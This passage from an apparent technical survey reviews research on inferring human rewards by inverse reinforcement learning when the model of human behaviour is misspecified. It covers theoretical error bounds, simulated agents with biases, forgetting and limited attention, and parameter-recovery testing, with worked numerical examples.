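Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, describe a reward function by one or more numbers θ, such as the cost of a breakdown. The observer picks the θ that makes the observed choices most probable. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one. The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

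$$D(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi^*(a|s)\,\ln\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\tilde\pi(a|s)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is how the person really chooses and $\tilde\pi$ is how the model predicts that someone with her true reward would choose. It is zero if the two agree. At the true cost of 10, the observer's model predicts repairs on 67% of evenings instead of 25%, which makes the divergence 0.37.

Nobody can calculate this number for a real person without knowing her true reward. A good fit doesn't show that the number is small, since the model matches the cyclist's behaviour exactly at the inferred cost of 3.3.

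#### A small error in the worst possible place

The first main result, Theorem 2, is discouraging for problems with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any finite record of behaviour, Hong and colleagues construct a possible person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward. Each recorded action is the one that person was most likely to take, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

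The construction puts a narrow spike of probability on exactly the actions in the record. In the example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 prefer low numbers, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. Only people with θ below 0.001 have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely to choose a number in a tiny interval around 1. When a person with the quirk chooses 1, an observer whose model leaves it out infers that her θ is about 1. If the interval is a trillionth wide, she chooses a number in it only about 3 times in 10,000, and the divergence between her behaviour and the observer's model is about 0.006.

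So the recorded action is her most likely one only in the sense that no other point has a higher probability density. She would almost never choose anything near it. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur exactly where the data fall. It also requires infinitely many actions. If she had four buttons to press, an unattractive one could become her most likely choice only through a large shift in probability, which would increase the divergence.

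#### A condition that rules this out

Theorem 3 is the hopeful one:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

The left side is the squared error in the reward, averaged over the records the person might have produced. The right side averages the divergence over the states she visits, so the model can be badly wrong about states she never visits without affecting the bound. If c = 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 4 × 0.02 = 0.08, so the typical error is at most about 0.28. An error of that size is small if θ could be anything from 1 to 4, but not if θ has to lie between 0 and 1.

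The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. If the logarithm of an action's probability is plotted against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola of curvature c, so it can't have two peaks or a flat stretch. Hong and colleagues give the example that if someone already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, making the chocolate better should never make them switch to vanilla. They also give a counterexample, a three-by-three grid in which going up from the centre is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, so someone who goes up might have a low θ or a high one.

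With unlimited data, the theorem has a short proof. The observer's θ maximises the model's average log-probability, which is at least $cd^2/2$ lower at the true θ, a distance $d$ away. This drop cannot exceed the divergence, because no choice of θ makes the model fit the person's behaviour better than her own policy does. Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both the person and the model, but this argument needs it only for the model, which the observer wrote and can check.

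The bound may be too loose to be useful. For a softmax choice between two options, the curvature with respect to the difference in reward is $\beta^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of picking the first option. With β = 1 this never exceeds 0.25, and it falls to about 0.05 when the person picks the same option 95% of the time. People who choose consistently therefore reveal little about how strongly they care. For the cyclist, if the observer considers breakdown costs from 0 to 10, c is about 0.0077 and the bound allows an error of 9.8 units. The actual error was 6.7, so the theorem holds, but the bound adds little because the range of candidates already limited the error to 10.

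The bound also has no term for the number of observations. Hong and colleagues assume that the correct model, fitted to the same data, would recover the true reward, so any sampling error adds to the error that the bound covers.

#### False beliefs and impatience

Hong and colleagues then bound the divergence itself for two human failings. For false beliefs about where actions lead,

$$D \le \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P,$$

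where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, and $\Delta_P$ the greatest total difference between the probabilities the person believes and those the observer assumes. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of $\Delta_P$ is 8/0.0001 = 80,000. To guarantee a divergence of 0.02, the two sets of probabilities would have to agree to within 0.00000025.

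The bound for impatience is similar. If the person's discount factor is 0.98 and the observer assumes 0.99, the bound allows a divergence of 400. These are upper limits, and real divergences may be far below them. If the log-concavity condition holds, they imply that the reward error goes to zero as the error in the assumed beliefs or patience goes to zero.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies rewards learned from people's comparisons of outcomes and finds that the bias from mistaken beliefs shrinks with the square root of the belief error. Hong and colleagues' earlier bound, for a different method, scales the same way because it limits the squared error. In both, guaranteeing a reward ten times more accurate requires beliefs a hundred times more accurate. Long horizons weaken the guarantee even when the observer has the right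 behavioural model. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the bound on the reward error multiplies any error in the estimated policy by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99.

### Tests on simulated and human pilots

Because the bounds are so loose, the experiments matter more than usual. Hong and colleagues first simulated walkers on three grids of eight by four squares. Reaching the goal was worth 3, and the observer considered 64 possible values for it between 1 and 4. A waypoint was worth 1 and lava was worth nothing, and entering either one trapped the walker. Three moves in ten went in the wrong direction.

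Some simulated walkers underestimated this risk and headed for the distant goal past the lava. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. An observer who assumed softmax choice with correct beliefs and the correct discount factor might overestimate how much the first group valued the goal and underestimate how much the second group did. As the researchers increased each bias step by step, the reward error grew more slowly than the divergence in all three grids, and it was small when the divergence was small.

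They found the same in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown part of the reward was the pad's position, one of 32 candidates. One kind of simulated pilot misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways, and another had not finished learning to fly. The observer saw 10,000 observations at a time and assumed the pilot was near-optimal.

All of these experiments had only one unknown number, though. When a reward has several components, an observer can wrongly raise its estimate of one and lower its estimate of another to compensate, an error that could not occur in these experiments.

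#### Ten people and one clone

For the human test, Hong and colleagues simplified the controls and recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. They thank members of their own lab and Berkeley's wider AI group for the demonstrations. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before moving far enough sideways to reach the landing pad, particularly when it was off-centre.

The researchers pooled the ten players' trajectories and trained a neural network to imitate them. They treated this clone as the true human policy. The observer's model acted like the clone with some probability and like a near-optimal pilot the rest of the time. As the clone's share increased, both the divergence and the reward error fell. The pattern was the same when they kept the model fixed and mixed the near-optimal pilot into the demonstrator instead.

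This result is encouraging in one respect: the habits of real players, as far as the network picked them up, did not make a slightly wrong model produce a terrible estimate. But the improving model converged on the demonstrator's policy, which stood for the truth, and matched it exactly at a share of 100%. The inference therefore had to become correct eventually, and the experiment could only show how smoothly it did so. A psychologist improving a theory of how people fly has no such guarantee. She may get gravity right and reaction times wrong, and her next model may give a worse estimate of the reward than her last.

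The test also doesn't measure how well an observer can infer an individual player's goal. If one player habitually overshoots the pad and another undershoots it, a clone trained on both might land in the middle, and an observer could infer the clone's goal correctly while being wrong about both players. Anything the network failed to copy was also missing from both the ground truth and the model. In effect, this was a recovery test on a synthetic agent that resembled people, which is better than using one that doesn't, but it is not yet a test on people.

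### Which errors each model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask whether the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one, not how large the error is. They use two standards of equivalence: the weaker requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters when nobody can compute the best policy, as in most complicated environments. For each behavioural model, they work out exactly which departures from it leave the inferred reward equivalent, assuming unlimited data.

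| Model the observer assumes | Departures that leave the best policies right | Departures that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimiser | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational choice | Any policy that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest | A wrong β only |
| Maximum entropy | A wrong entropy weight, and some others with no simple description | A wrong entropy weight only |

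The Boltzmann model does well by the weaker standard. Suppose three options are worth 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the model predicts that a person will choose them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Suppose a real person instead picks the best option 60% of the time, the middle one 15% and the worst 25%, perhaps because the worst is nearest to hand. An observer using the model still identifies the best option but ranks the worst above the middle one. If the best option sells out, an assistant relying on that ranking will hand over the worst option instead of the middle one.

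The maximum-entropy model needs more care because it assumes that people like variety. An agent that likes variety may prefer a situation with many tolerable options to one with a single good option, so its most frequent action needn't be the one with the highest reward. An observer who wrongly assumes that someone likes variety may therefore misinterpret their most frequent action.

A wrong β is harmless under both standards because it only rescales the reward, as in the ten-trial example. The scale does matter when weighing one person's wishes against another's.

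#### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor γ or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that this is awkward because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to establish afterwards which value the person used. But their standard was exact equivalence. In 2022 they presumed that an almost correct γ would give an almost correct ranking, but left the question open.

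*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in an inferred reward as its distance from the true one. The measure ignores differences that can't affect how the rewards rank policies, such as reward shaping and scale. A distance of 0 means the same ranking, 1 means the reverse ranking, and about 0.5 means the two rewards are unrelated. If the distance is small, acting on the inferred reward is guaranteed to leave the person only slightly worse off, relative to the most she could gain or lose. But a small error in the observer's model doesn't always lead to a small distance. Even if the assumed discount factor γ is only slightly wrong, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. The same holds for slightly wrong transition probabilities.

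A variant of one of their examples shows how a small error in the assumed discount factor can reverse a preference. A traveller can go straight to her destination or stop on the way. Stopping gives her a reward of 91.5 immediately and a penalty of 100 one step later. Her discount factor is 0.91, so the stop is worth 91.5 − 91 = 0.5 to her, and she slightly prefers it. The observer knows about the later penalty but assumes a discount factor of 0.90, and so infers an immediate reward of 90.5, about 1% too low, because 90.5 − 90 is also 0.5. Suppose an assistant then plans her next journey using this inferred reward and her true discount factor. It values the stop at 90.5 − 91 = −0.5 and takes her straight to her destination, although she would rather stop.

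The reversal happens only when two large rewards nearly cancel. If she gained 2 units by stopping and lost 1 later, the observer would infer 1.99 instead of 2, and the assistant would still make the right choice.

Wrong assumptions about dynamics can cause worse errors, since the rewards needn't be large. In an example adapted from the same paper, two women believe that a floor is slippery, and that a step to the right will take them straight to the right or along either neighbouring diagonal, with a one-in-three chance of each. The first woman gains 1 wherever she lands. The second loses 1 if she goes straight and gains 2 on either diagonal. Both expect to gain 1 on average, so they behave identically. An observer who thinks that steps go where people aim them will conclude that both enjoy going straight to the right, when the second in fact dislikes it.

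Skalse and Abate also show that in general no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy ones, guarantees that a small change in behaviour produces a small change in the inferred ranking. The simplest reason is that two nearly indifferent people can behave almost identically while having opposite preferences. With β = 1, someone who values A at 0.01 more than B picks it 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. An observer would need about 160,000 choices to distinguish the first person from a coin toss at two standard errors. Excluding small reward functions doesn't help, because a large one can still consist almost entirely of shaping, which doesn't show up in behaviour.

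### Average case and worst case

The two sets of results are compatible because they measure error differently. Suppose an observer confuses the two nearly indifferent people, for whom A and B differ in reward by only 0.01. By Hong and colleagues' measure, the squared error in the difference between A and B is 0.0004, which is negligible. By Skalse and Abate's measure, the error is the largest possible, because the inferred ranking is reversed and that 0.01 is all that is at stake in the choice.

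Skalse and Abate object to squared distance because it places a reward far from ten times that reward, although the two rank all policies alike. Hong and colleagues accept that better measures exist, but they chose to measure distance between rewards rather than performance because an observer often doesn't know where someone will use the reward, and some environments amplify any small disagreement. Their log-concavity condition also excludes much of what Skalse and Abate's counterexamples rely on. If a reward can change without changing behaviour, the log-probability is flat in that direction, c is zero, and the bound is infinite.

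Worst-case error is the largest error that any admissible person could cause, so a single counterexample is enough to make it large. Average-case error is the error an observer should expect for people drawn from a given population. Suppose many travellers face the stop with a later penalty of 100, and its true net value to them is spread evenly between −10 and 10. The observer makes the same mistake about γ for all of them, which lowers the inferred value by 1. This reverses the ranking only for the 5% who value the stop at between 0 and 1. They lose half a unit each on average, which is 0.025 units when averaged over everyone. The worst case in the same population is still a complete reversal. The error always goes against stopping, so observing more travellers would not cancel it out.

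Hong and colleagues average over the records that one person might produce and the states she visits, but a claim about typical people would also need an average over rewards and biases. To support such a claim within their framework, Skalse and Abate suggest choosing a set of rewards that probably contains the true one, making sure the algorithm picks from it, and proving robustness within the set. Restricting the set can help a great deal. For example, if people only cared about a single transition, a wrong discount factor γ would no longer lead to the wrong optimal policy, but only because patience would no longer affect which policy is best.

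Some newer stability results guarantee less than they may seem to. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that the reward error is at most the policy error divided by a constant μ. But μ comes from a penalty that the researcher adds to select a single reward, and the theorem bounds the distance to that reward, which may not be what the person wants. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when an observer estimates the dynamics from data, every reward that fits the true problem is close to some reward that fits the estimated one. The theorem does not imply that an algorithm will pick that nearby reward.

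None of these results measures how people err. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite observable differences between human data and data simulated from the standard models, and they don't expect anyone to remove misspecification completely except perhaps in very narrow domains. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a condition under which misspecification does little harm: if some reward close to the true one explains the person's behaviour, the learned reward will transfer to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does. The cyclist's case doesn't meet this condition, because although a reward explains her behaviour perfectly, its breakdown cost is a third of the real one.

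## Simulated agents with known goals and known biases

Hong and colleagues, and Skalse and Abate, proved how a wrong model of a person can affect the inferred reward. How much particular human failings harm the inference has to be measured, and researchers can do this with simulated agents by programming both the reward and the failing. Chan and colleagues did this for an unusually wide range of failings.

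### Biases as changes to one equation

An unbiased agent can find the value of every state from the Bellman equation,

$$V(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\,].$$

Value iteration starts with a guess at $V$, calculates the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, uses the result as its next guess, and repeats until the values stop changing. Chan and colleagues created biased agents by changing one part of this calculation at a time.

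| Bias | Alteration |
|---|---|
| Noise | An average weighted by exp(β × value) replaces the maximum, and the agent chooses by the softmax rule |
| Illusion of control | The agent raises each probability to the power n and rescales |
| Optimism or pessimism | The agent multiplies each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescales |
| Loss aversion (prospect bias) | A gain of r counts as ln(1 + r) and a loss of r as −c ln(1 + r) |
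| Attention to extremes | The agent cares about the largest single reward on the way instead of the total |
| Myopia | The agent uses a smaller γ, or stops after h rounds of the calculation |
| Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V)/(1 + kV) replaces r + γV |

The parameters n, ω and k set the strength of each bias. With n = 2, an agent whose moves succeed 80% of the time plans as if they succeeded 94% of the time. With ω = 3.16, an agent treats a fair coin toss for 1 unit as a 96% chance of winning. The hyperbolic rule has no term for delay, but applying it repeatedly produces hyperbolic discounting. With k = 0.1, a prize of 10 is worth 5 when it is one step away, 3.3 at two steps and 2.5 at three, so each extra step of waiting reduces the value by less than the one before.

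### What a biased agent can reveal

The main experiment used 20 randomly generated problems with 10 states and 2 actions, in which each action led to one of two possible next states. Three states had rewards, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. The observer knew exactly how the agent was biased, watched it for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and computed the posterior without approximation.

For every bias except loss aversion, Chan and colleagues found at least one strength at which the observer, given enough data, inferred the reward better from the biased agent than from a perfectly rational one. The advantage grew with the length of the record. After 30 steps, optimism with ω = 3.16 allowed the best inference, followed by illusion of control with n = 0.1 and noise with β = 10.

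These were the best settings for each bias, chosen after the fact, and many other settings made the inference worse. The name "illusion of control" is also misleading here, because only values of n above 1 exaggerate the agent's control. With n = 0.1, the agent treats an 80% chance of success as 53%, so it believes its choices hardly matter.

A bias can make an agent's choices more informative to an observer. For example, suppose an agent can take a near prize, which is worth 1 or 3 with equal chance, or walk two more steps to a far prize worth 10. The agent knows what the near prize is worth and the observer doesn't. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the far prize is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to the agent, so it always walks on and the observer learns nothing. With γ = 0.5, the far prize is worth only 2.5, so the agent takes the near prize if it is worth 3 and walks on if it is worth 1. The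 observer can then infer the near prize's value from the agent's choice, gaining one bit of information.

A rational agent's behaviour doesn't reveal which of two rewards it has when the same plan is best under both. Chan and colleagues found cases like this on a five-by-five sheet of ice with a hole and two prizes. When the larger prize was worth 4, a rational agent went round the hole to reach it whether the smaller prize was worth 1 or nothing. An agent that planned only five steps ahead went for the smaller prize when it was worth 1.

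They also simulated a driver who wanted to merge into a lane between two slower cars while keeping up speed. The observer had to work out which of four weights the driver placed on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer gained almost no information (0.004 out of a possible ln 4, or 1.39). The gain was 0.56 for a driver who planned five steps ahead, which matches separating one weight from the other three, and 0.70 for one who planned three, which matches splitting the four into two pairs. The observer could partly tell the weights apart in these cases because short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake.

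Chan and colleagues also prove that the advantage has no upper limit. Suppose one action is worth θ, a positive whole number, and the other is worth 0. A rational agent makes the same choice for every θ, but an observer who knows a Boltzmann-rational agent's exact choice probabilities can work out θ. Real observers, however, have to estimate those probabilities from choices. With β = 1, telling θ = 1 from θ = 2 at two standard errors takes about 35 choices, and telling 5 from 6 takes about 1,500.

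### Assuming the wrong bias

All these gains require the observer to know the bias. A rational agent with γ = 0.9 would give up 8.1 for the near prize only if it valued that prize at 8.1 or more. If the observer of the two prizes assumes the agent is rational in this way and considers such values possible, the observer will infer a value that high, although the prize is really worth 3.

The inference gets worse if we change what the observer doesn't know. Suppose the near prize is known to be worth 3, and the far prize is worth either 10 or 2. The agent with γ = 0.5 takes the near prize in both cases, because the far one is worth only 2.5 or 0.5 to it. An observer who knows this learns nothing from the choice and stays at 50:50. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 and softmax choice with β = 1 expects the agent to walk on to the far prize 99.4% of the time if that prize is worth 10. After seeing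 one choice, this observer is 99.2% sure that the far prize is worth 2. Its score, averaged over the two possible values, is 2.45 (lower is better), compared with 0.69 for an observer who hasn't seen the choice.

Chan and colleagues found that when an observer assumed biased agents were Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its inference could be worse than keeping the prior. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than switching from one correctly modelled bias to another. The driving task gave the same result.

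In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Even confusing the two kinds of myopia, a low γ and a short planning horizon, was better than ignoring myopia. So imperfect corrections can help an observer who knows roughly what is wrong with the agent's planning and has no other biases to deal with.

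### Learning the bias from data

An observer who doesn't know the type of bias could try to learn it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this on randomly generated 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. The demonstrators were an optimal agent and five biased ones. The myopic agent saw only nearby rewards. The overconfident agent overestimated the probability of a move's most likely result, and the underconfident agent underestimated it. The other two agents discounted hyperbolically. The naive one set out for a large reward but gave in to a smaller one on the way, while the sophisticated one foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. Adding a version of each agent with Boltzmann noise brought the total to twelve demonstrators.

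The observer modelled the demonstrator's planning with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate repeated Bellman updates. Training adjusts the network until it turns rewards into the demonstrator's policies. The observer can then keep the network fixed and adjust a guessed reward until the output matches an observed policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the planner and the reward cannot both be learned from behaviour alone, so Shah and colleagues added assumptions. In both versions of their method, they assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way on similar grids. In one, the observer also knew the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrated policies and had to infer the other 1,000. In the other, the observer knew no rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. For this version, they first trained the network on simulated optimal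 agents, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the 8,000 policies.

To score an inferred reward, they planned optimally with it and measured how much true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging their results separately for demonstrators with and without noise gives:

| Observer's model of planning | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
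| Network trained on optimal agents | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann agents | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network trained on the demonstrator, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network trained on the demonstrator, no rewards known | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation for a rational agent | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, learning the bias did better than assuming optimality or Boltzmann noise with the same kind of network. But the network did worse than exact planning. With an optimal demonstrator, exact planning earned 98.1% of the maximum, while the learned planner earned 86.9% with known rewards and 86.2% without (the results table has 88.5% for the joint training described above). Shah and colleagues concluded that the approximation lost more than the bias correction gained, and recommended combining flexible learning with knowledge of specific biases.

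The table supports this conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. For them, learning the bias gained nothing over a network trained on optimal agents, while exact planning gained about nine points, even though its model was wrong for five of the six demonstrators. Exact planning did terribly with noisy demonstrators. It earned only 8.7% when the demonstrator was optimal apart from Boltzmann noise. In this experiment, ignoring noise hurt performance much more than ignoring hyperbolic discounting or overconfidence.

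The scoring may explain why the biases did so little damage. As Shah and colleagues point out, a demonstrator that eventually reaches the best square shows the observer where it is, and a plan to go there and stay can earn nearly all the available reward. The observer can therefore score highly even if it infers the wrong rewards for most of the grid.

#### Good predictions from a worthless reward

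In an appendix experiment, Shah and colleagues skipped the initial training on optimal agents, and planning with the rewards inferred by joint training earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet those rewards, combined with the learned planner, correctly predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids with the walls rearranged. The version with the initial training predicted 64%, and the exact calculation, which had the best rewards, predicted only 26%, though many squares had several equally good moves, which makes the exact move hard to predict.

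The method with the worthless reward did better than its rivals on a transfer test, as defined in the first section, because its planner compensated for the reward's errors. A researcher studying people would have had only the prediction scores, and so would have picked this method.

#### Skipping the planner

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) revisited the same grids in *Supervised Reward Inference*. They trained a network to infer the reward directly from a policy, without modelling the planner. Over 30 trials, the network came close to the maximum score for every type of demonstrator, and matched or beat the planner trained with known rewards in every condition. They conjecture that learning a planner and then inverting it was the bottleneck.

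Their method can also infer a reward from behaviour that isn't an attempt to achieve the goal. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a goal location, but the demonstrations were only gestures towards that location, without picking up the object. A new policy trained on the inferred reward moved the object 82% of the way there on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Systematic errors harmed the inference less than random ones, as long as different goals still produced different behaviour.

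This approach requires a large set of examples with known answers. The robot experiments normally used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their true rewards. When the demonstrations circled around the wrong spot, the score on the pick-and-place task was 78% with that much data and 2% with 80 tasks of 100 labelled states each. The training demonstrations must also come from the same kind of demonstrator as the ones to be interpreted. A programmer can generate such examples at will for simulated agents, but for people the labels would have to come from tasks in which the experimenter already knows what the person wants.

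### Agents that learn, forget or overlook things

The agents described so far have fixed policies, as Ramachandran and Amir's method assumes, but people who are new to a task change their behaviour as they learn. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated agents that initially estimate the value of every action as zero. The agents choose actions by applying the softmax rule to their current estimates, which they update after each attempt.

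Suppose an agent has two levers, and each delivers an apple or a banana at random. An experienced agent knows that the levers are equivalent, so its choices reveal nothing about which fruit it prefers. A learner's first choice reveals nothing either. But if the first pull delivers an apple and the learner then tends to choose the same lever, an observer can infer from this change in behaviour that the learner probably likes apples.

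Watching an agent learn can reveal differences between reward functions that, as the second section showed, don't appear in a fixed softmax policy. Giles and Chan built a problem with four states, three actions and four reward functions that differed only by shaping. After watching 500 attempts by a learner with β = 5, the observer was practically certain of the true reward. This is possible because a learner, unlike an experienced agent, doesn't yet know the value of every action. If the first action it tries gives a reward of 5, that action looks better than the untried ones, which are still valued at zero, and the learner will probably repeat it. If shaping changes the 5 to −5, the learner will probably try something else.

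The starting expectation of zero matters a lot here. Someone who expected 10 will be disappointed with 5 and move on. An observer who assumes she expected 0 will conclude that she disliked what she got.

On a five-by-five grid with 25 candidate rewards, learners revealed more about their rewards than experienced agents did when choices were noisy (β = 2), but less when choices were less noisy (β = 10). In random problems with three to six states, each attempt by a learner was less informative than one by an experienced agent, but the learner's 200 attempts were more informative in total. Giles and Chan explain that an experienced agent's choices keep giving evidence on the same question, while a learner's give weaker evidence on many different ones.

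As with other biases, the observer has to know about the agent's learning. The true reward on the grid had a prior probability of 4%. After 181 attempts, this probability had barely risen for an observer who mistook a learner for an experienced agent, or the reverse. It typically reached 20% or more for an observer who knew that the agent was learning but had the details of the learning rule somewhat wrong. The error was worst early on, which supports the common practice of letting people practise before recording their demonstrations.

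#### Limited memory

In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated agents that plan sensibly but forget. In a T-shaped maze, the agent can look at an object in a room at the bottom and must then go to the arm at the top that contains the same object. At every step, each stored sighting of the object disappears with a fixed probability, the memory decay rate. With a rate of 0.4, one sighting survives three more steps with probability 0.6³ ≈ 0.22, and at least one of two sightings survives with probability 0.39.

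The agents took their own forgetting into account when choosing what to do. An agent with perfect memory glanced at the object and left. At a decay rate of 0.4, the agent stayed to look several times, and at 0.7 it sometimes turned back to check again. An agent that forgot everything immediately guessed without looking.

The observer tracked many combinations of a decay rate and the current contents of the agent's memory, and gave more weight to those that made the observed moves likely. Zhu and colleagues tested it on 11 decay rates from 0 to 1, with five runs each. The average error in the estimated rate had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and was 0.009 after 100. A simulated assistant that used these estimates learned to leave agents with good memories alone, to remind moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and to tell the most forgetful ones where to go.

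In this experiment, the observer inferred the agent's memory limit and a belief. It already knew the agent's goal, the layout of the maze and the mathematical form of the forgetting. If the goal had been unknown too, an agent that turned back to check might have been forgetful or more averse to mistakes than most, or it might have had a preference for the room.

#### Limited attention

Agents may also leave things out of their plans. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates drivers who choose which objects to consider before they plan. A driver tends to consider objects that matter for the route, but may also habitually notice or ignore a type of object. For instance, someone who learned to drive in southern California might ignore ice.

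The observer was given the reward and estimated the strength of three such habits for 1,000 simulated drivers, from 125 short drives each. It estimated the habits for ice and traffic cones well, but the habit for parked cars poorly. Hitting a parked car carried a penalty of 100 units and ended the drive, so drivers considered parked cars whatever their habits, and the habit rarely showed in their driving. In a more realistic simulator, with ten scenes taken from recorded traffic, the observer recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each.

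Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary IRL observer could explain a driver's inattention to ice as a liking for ice. They generated 100 drives by a driver who tended to ignore ice, gave the observer the true rewards, and let it add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the noise and the discount factor. It still couldn't reproduce the behaviour. The original driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted one mostly avoided the second patch and sometimes failed to reach the goal. In this case the poor fit would have revealed that the model was wrong, unlike in the cyclist's case, where the wrong model fitted perfectly. But the researchers chose the scene to show that such failures can happen, so we can't use it to estimate how often a wrong model fits poorly.

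### The same model on both sides

None of these studies fitted its model to a person's choices. In most of the successful recoveries, the observer's model was the program that had produced the behaviour, with one or a few parameters unknown. Zhu and colleagues' observer recovered decay rates because forgetting in the maze followed exactly the rule in the observer's model, and the result would have been the same however human memory works. Success in such a test means that the behaviour contains enough information to estimate the unknown parameters and that the algorithm can extract it.

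Testing with a deliberately wrong model is more demanding, but the programmer still chooses what is wrong. Chan and colleagues explain that they used simulations partly because experimenters can't assign biases to people. People have a mixture of biases, and psychologists have probably not discovered all of them.

Mixtures of biases matter because one bias can offset another. In the two-prize example, suppose that the far prize, worth 10, is there only half the time, but a woman with γ = 0.64 optimistically believes that it is always there. She values the walk at 0.64² × 10 = 4.1, which an observer can work out from the near prizes she gives up for it. An observer who assumes that she is patient (γ = 0.9) and realistic divides 4.1 by 0.81 × 0.5 and infers that the prize is worth 10.1 to her, which is almost right. An observer who knows that she is impatient, but not that she is optimistic,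 divides by 0.41 × 0.5 and infers 20. So the finding that identifying the type of bias helps, which came from agents with one bias each, may not hold for people with several.

Failures in simulation generalise to people better than successes do. One simulated agent is enough to prove that an observer can misread a short-sighted choice. But the finding that irrationality helps inference applies to people only if they have suitable biases of suitable strength and the observer knows what those biases are. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. The observer would then know the bias, provided people could plan exactly three steps ahead on request and suppress their other biases.

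## Repeated measurement of the same people

If a method infers different values for the same person in March and April, either the person has changed or at least one inference is wrong. Cognitive scientists first use simulated agents to find how closely two estimates could agree, then invite real people back to measure them a second time.

### Recovery tests with realistic settings

In cognitive science, parameter recovery is a recovery test whose settings come from real data. The researcher fits a model to each participant's choices. In a learning task, this typically gives a rationality parameter β and a learning rate α, which determines how far one outcome shifts an expectation. After an outcome $r$, the expected value $V$ becomes $V+\alpha(r-V)$. The researcher then simulates agents with the fitted parameters, refits the model to the agents' choices, and correlates the new estimates with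 the parameters used in the simulation.

Some parameters can be estimated much better than others even when the model is exactly right. Rmus, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial neural networks for model identification and parameter estimation*, simulated records of a few hundred trials from a four-parameter learning model. The correlation between true and estimated values was 0.91 for β but only 0.52 for the learning rate after good outcomes. A standard statistical method and a neural network did about equally well on each parameter, which suggests that the choices contained little information about that learning rate.

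A high correlation is also a lenient standard. A procedure whose estimates were all double the true values would have a correlation of 1. The correlation also rises when the simulated agents are more varied. If the estimation error has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.71 when the true values have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.95 when their standard deviation is 3.

Model recovery tests whether researchers can tell from the data which model produced them. The researcher simulates agents from each candidate model, fits all the candidates to every simulated record, and counts how often the comparison selects the true model. Usée, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) did this in *Agent-Based Behavioral Modeling of Human Associative Learning* for a task with four patterns of circles. Each pattern hid either two or six coins and carried either a 10% or an 80% risk of an unpleasant electric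 shock. After each of 40 trials, the participant said which combination the pattern stood for.

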